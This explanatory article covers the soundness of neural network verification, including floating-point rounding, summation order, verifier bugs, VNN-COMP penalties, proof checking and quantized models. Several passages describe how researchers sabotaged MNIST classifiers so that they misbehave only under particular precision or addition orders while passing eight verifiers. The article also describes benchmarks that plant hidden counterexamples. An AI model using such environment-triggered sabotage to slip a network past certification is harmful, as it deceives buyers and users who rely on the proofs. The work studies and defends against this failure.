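| Format | Smallest whole number that stays the same when 1 is added |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |
| 32-bit, the usual default | 16,777,216 |
| bfloat16 | 256 |
| 8-bit floating point (E4M3) | 16 |

(Chips often keep running sums in a longer format than the numbers they add, which reduces the problem.)

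Rounding can also make a true property false. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, and at x = 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number between two representable numbers, and the computer rounds it up, so the denominator grows by more than it should.

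A neuron in VGG-16 can add up 25,088 products. A GPU divides this sum among many threads, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the GPU processes together. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format for networks in VNN-COMP, does not specify this order.

A standard result from numerical analysis limits the damage for every order. If a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about

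n · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 25,088 numbers, that is 0.15% of the sum of their absolute values. The actual error is usually far smaller because many roundings cancel. A proof that the correct class leads by a wide margin will therefore normally survive. A proof with almost no margin may not, and neither may one at a tiny radius, such as the noise level of 0.00000001 for the network that locates runway corners.

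### Networks that behave differently on another machine

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. They altered an MNIST classifier so that its answers depend on the arithmetic of the machine that runs it. The original classifier is a small network with two convolutional layers, trained to resist input changes of up to 0.1. Earlier researchers had used it to test Tjeng's mixed-integer verifier.

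In each of the following comparisons, the images and weights stay the same. One altered version labels 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy depends on the order of addition. On a GPU with PyTorch, it is 0.11% when the network processes one image at a time and 98.11% when it processes ten. A third version works normally in seven of the eight environments tested and fails in the other.

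Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images for an altered network. All eight passed on the easiest network and four passed on a harder one. All eight failed on the network that responds to precision and on the hardest of those that respond to the order of addition. None of the eight environments triggered the bad behaviour of this last network, but a different order of addition would. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder network to luck, because no theorem guarantees them.

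More precise verification would not help, because even a verifier that used exact arithmetic would describe the real-number function rather than what the deployed program does. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds on the program's output if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the program. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the output can fall outside the bounds. CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

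Because these networks were sabotaged, the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP into C code and found that known counterexamples still worked for 206 of 208 violated properties. This is a little evidence that rounding seldom changes the answer for small, ordinary networks, although it comes from testing counterexamples, not proofs. The sabotage matters most to a company that buys a trained network from someone it does not fully trust, since the network could have a certificate and still misbehave on the company's own chips.

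Szász and colleagues favour verifying the network for one fixed deployment environment, with the verifier following that environment's precision, rounding rules and order of operations exactly. They offer no implementation. Without strong assumptions of this kind, they expect the problem to require a prohibitive amount of computation, and they suggest that finding the order of additions that gives the lowest possible sum is probably NP-hard.

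A verifier could avoid computing the exact lowest sum by widening each neuron's bounds by the error formula above, which covers every order of addition. For the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, the formula allows an error of about 6 around the true sum of 1, so the widened bounds include the wrong answer 0. On a sabotaged network, such a verifier would return no verdict instead of certifying it. On an ordinary network, the extra width would be small in each layer but would grow with depth, as other looseness in the bounds does. Some libraries also compute convolutions with shortcuts such as the Winograd algorithm, which do more than reorder a sum and would need a separate error bound.

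### Verifying the code itself

The most direct solution is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function it implements. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give an example of what errors in other software can cost, a type conversion error that destroyed a rocket worth 370 million dollars.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 912 C programs. Some contain a single mathematical function or a layer with at most ten inputs, and others contain whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answer is known for each program, in some cases because the researchers tried every possible 32-bit input. The researchers gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect answers for 3%.

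| Programs | Number | Solved by the average tool | CBMC: correct (wrong) | ESBMC: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
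| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Results vary widely between tools, despite the single-digit averages for whole networks. CBMC answered 257 of the 711 whole-network programs correctly, or 36%. But its answers are hard to rely on, because across the whole benchmark it reported nonexistent violations in 121 of the 187 programs that satisfy their property and on which it gave a verdict. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 38 whole-network programs, about 5%. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, ran it without changes. PeSCo made the more dangerous kind of mistake, declaring ten faulty programs safe.

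The SAT ReLU networks allow a rough comparison between ESBMC and tools that ignore rounding. In VNN-COMP 2026, four of those tools solved all 100 instances, with formulas of up to 100 variables. ESBMC solved every C version with five variables, a few with eight, and none with more. The formulas, machines and time limits differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

Benchmarks with known answers help developers find bugs. Before the first NeuroCodeBench came out, ESBMC would have given 295 wrong answers on these programs because of an error in an unrelated part of the tool. The 2024 version would have given none. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

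### Hidden counterexamples

Neural network verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, and a false "proven" is hard to detect if nobody knows a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses networks trained to have known counterexamples. One part of the training loss makes the network mislabel a chosen point near the edge of the box of permitted inputs, and the other part, adversarial training, makes the network robust almost everywhere else. The benchmark includes an instance only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, fail to find the point.

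Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network takes between 10 and 75 numbers as input, far fewer than a digit image contains. They kept the networks small because a run that times out cannot reveal a bug in the verifier.

Three well-known tools reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, whose code was correct only for patches that don't overlap, and in these networks they do. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, on two vision transformers and a network with another activation function. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause. PyRAT and the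 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither handled the transformers.

The pooling error also shows that agreement between tools can be weak evidence, since two tools that share a library can produce the same error. Some of the SoundnessBench researchers also work on α,β-CROWN, so they published a test that their own tool had failed.

ACT's perfect score on the 2026 transformer benchmark looks even more doubtful given Marabou's result in 2023. Marabou also reported proving every instance of the transformer benchmark, and no competitor found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound.

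### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

SoundnessBench has been part of VNN-COMP since 2025. Every instance that year had a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues state in their report, so any "proven" result indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes true properties. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples for 45 and received a penalty on the remaining one.

Ladner and colleagues count penalised answers across the regular track. Agate, an early prototype, has 955. NeuralSAT, an established tool, has 94, followed by nnenum with 58, SuperSimple with 14, ACT with 10, SobolBox with 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN with 1 each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright have none.

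These figures include both false proofs and reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 86 come from safeNLP's sentence classifiers and eight from SoundnessBench. Other tools settled all 1,080 safeNLP instances, and NeuralSAT answered all but 28 of the true properties correctly, so at least 58 of its 86 safeNLP penalties must concern false properties. Either NeuralSAT declared these properties proven, which would be a serious bug, or it correctly called them violated but supplied an invalid counterexample. The published totals do not separate the two cases. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

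ACT's results on the slanted digits are suspicious. Eight of those 72 properties are false. ACT supplied one counterexample, received seven penalties and got credit for all 64 true properties. If the penalties were for false proofs, ACT answered "proven" for 71 of the 72 properties.

The count can also be too low, since it misses every false proof that no rival refuted.

### What counts as a counterexample

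Rounding complicates even the answer "violated", which should be easy to check. Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the limits of the specification by a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input, the input may be at most 1, and the output must stay below 1.00005. This property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input 1.0001 as a counterexample. The organisers would count that answer as correct, along with another tool's proof that the property holds.

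Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the specified set. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any other tool that claimed to have proved the property receives a penalty. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools are not penalised.

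Borderline cases remain unsettled. Two contradictory answers can still both receive points when the counterexample is valid only within the tolerance. The reference run also rounds, so a different version or processor might give the opposite verdict. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes results reproducible but that the results still depend on the implementation. In principle, a tool could lose points for a correct proof. For example, SoftSign never decreases in real arithmetic, but in a 32-bit run it can decrease between two inputs.

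### Proofs that a second program can check

Accepting a result of "proven" normally requires trusting the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues explain the alternative, in which the verifier outputs its proof and a much simpler program checks it, so that only the checker has to be correct.

The toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows what such a proof contains. To prove f ≤ 0.25, the verifier splits at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the two neurons output y₁ = x and y₂ = x, and a counterexample would need y₁ − y₂ > 0.25. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y₁ − y₂ = 0, which contradicts this. The proof records the split and, for each case, the multipliers that produce the contradiction (here 1 and −1), so the checker only multiplies and adds. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution.

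*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Omri Isac and three colleagues, added proof production to Marabou. They describe the overhead of recording a proof as small, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The bigger problem is size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls the proofs extremely large, because the verifier stores many intermediate results that the final argument may not need. Its best method for removing unneeded results makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%.

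This is difficult for perception models because of the storage required. With one four-byte multiplier per ReLU, each case takes 1.2 kilobytes for an ACAS Xu network and 54 megabytes for VGG-16. A search with 1,000 cases would produce 54 gigabytes for one VGG-16 image, not counting intermediate results. Many multipliers may be zero, which would save space.

Proof production can also rule out techniques that make verification faster. Existing proof-producing tools do not support abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof that would support it. The first part shows that the property holds for the simpler network, and the second shows that the simpler network's possible outputs include those of the original.

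The proof checker can have bugs too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The researchers used Imandra to prove the checker's mathematics, including the Farkas lemma. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes the use of arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Greater reliability usually reduces scalability, according to that paper, so the checker offers several modes that balance the two.

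Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team have also worked with Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking proofs. Without such proofs, two of the 18 VGG-16 results in the competition depend entirely on α,β-CROWN being correct, because no other tool proved them.

Checking a proof guards against bugs in the verifier, but even a flawless checker using exact arithmetic certifies only the real-number network, not the deployed program. Some of the classifiers that Szász and colleagues sabotaged could therefore still pass, because their faults appear only when the computer rounds.

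### Quantized and compiled models

Before a perception model goes into a vehicle or a phone, engineers often quantize it, storing its weights and intermediate values as small integers. This changes the function far more than floating-point rounding does. Suppose a neuron has 576 inputs between 0 and 1, and weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Storing the weights in 8 bits can shift each by up to 0.002, so the weighted sum of the inputs can change by as much as 1.1. By comparison, adding the same products in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic produces an error of at most about 0.01. The quantized network therefore needs its own proof, even if the original network has been verified.

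Quantized networks have an advantage because integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions does not affect the result as long as the sum stays within range. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 65,000 products of two 8-bit numbers, and the longest sum in VGG-16 has 25,088. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which also uses integer addition, as a promising route to practical soundness because its rounding error has a known limit.

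The verifier then has to handle the rounding between layers, which turns smooth functions into step functions. With 8 bits the steps are small, and a relaxation can cover them by widening each bound by half a step. The steps are largest with one bit, as in the binarized traffic-sign classifiers, for which no tool in the 2026 competition proved any property.

For production models, these problems add less to the gap than network size and missing specifications, provided that the network comes from a trusted source and its proofs leave some margin. Widening bounds to allow for rounding looks practical, and tests with known answers catch many bugs. A guarantee about the exact code is much further away, because software verifiers already fail on most networks in NeuroCodeBench, and VGG-16 has about 800 times as many parameters as the largest network in that benchmark. An aircraft maker can avoid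 some of these problems by choosing one chip, one library and one order of operations, then verifying that build. This is harder for a YOLO detector, which may run on many kinds of device, because a software update on any of them can change the arithmetic.
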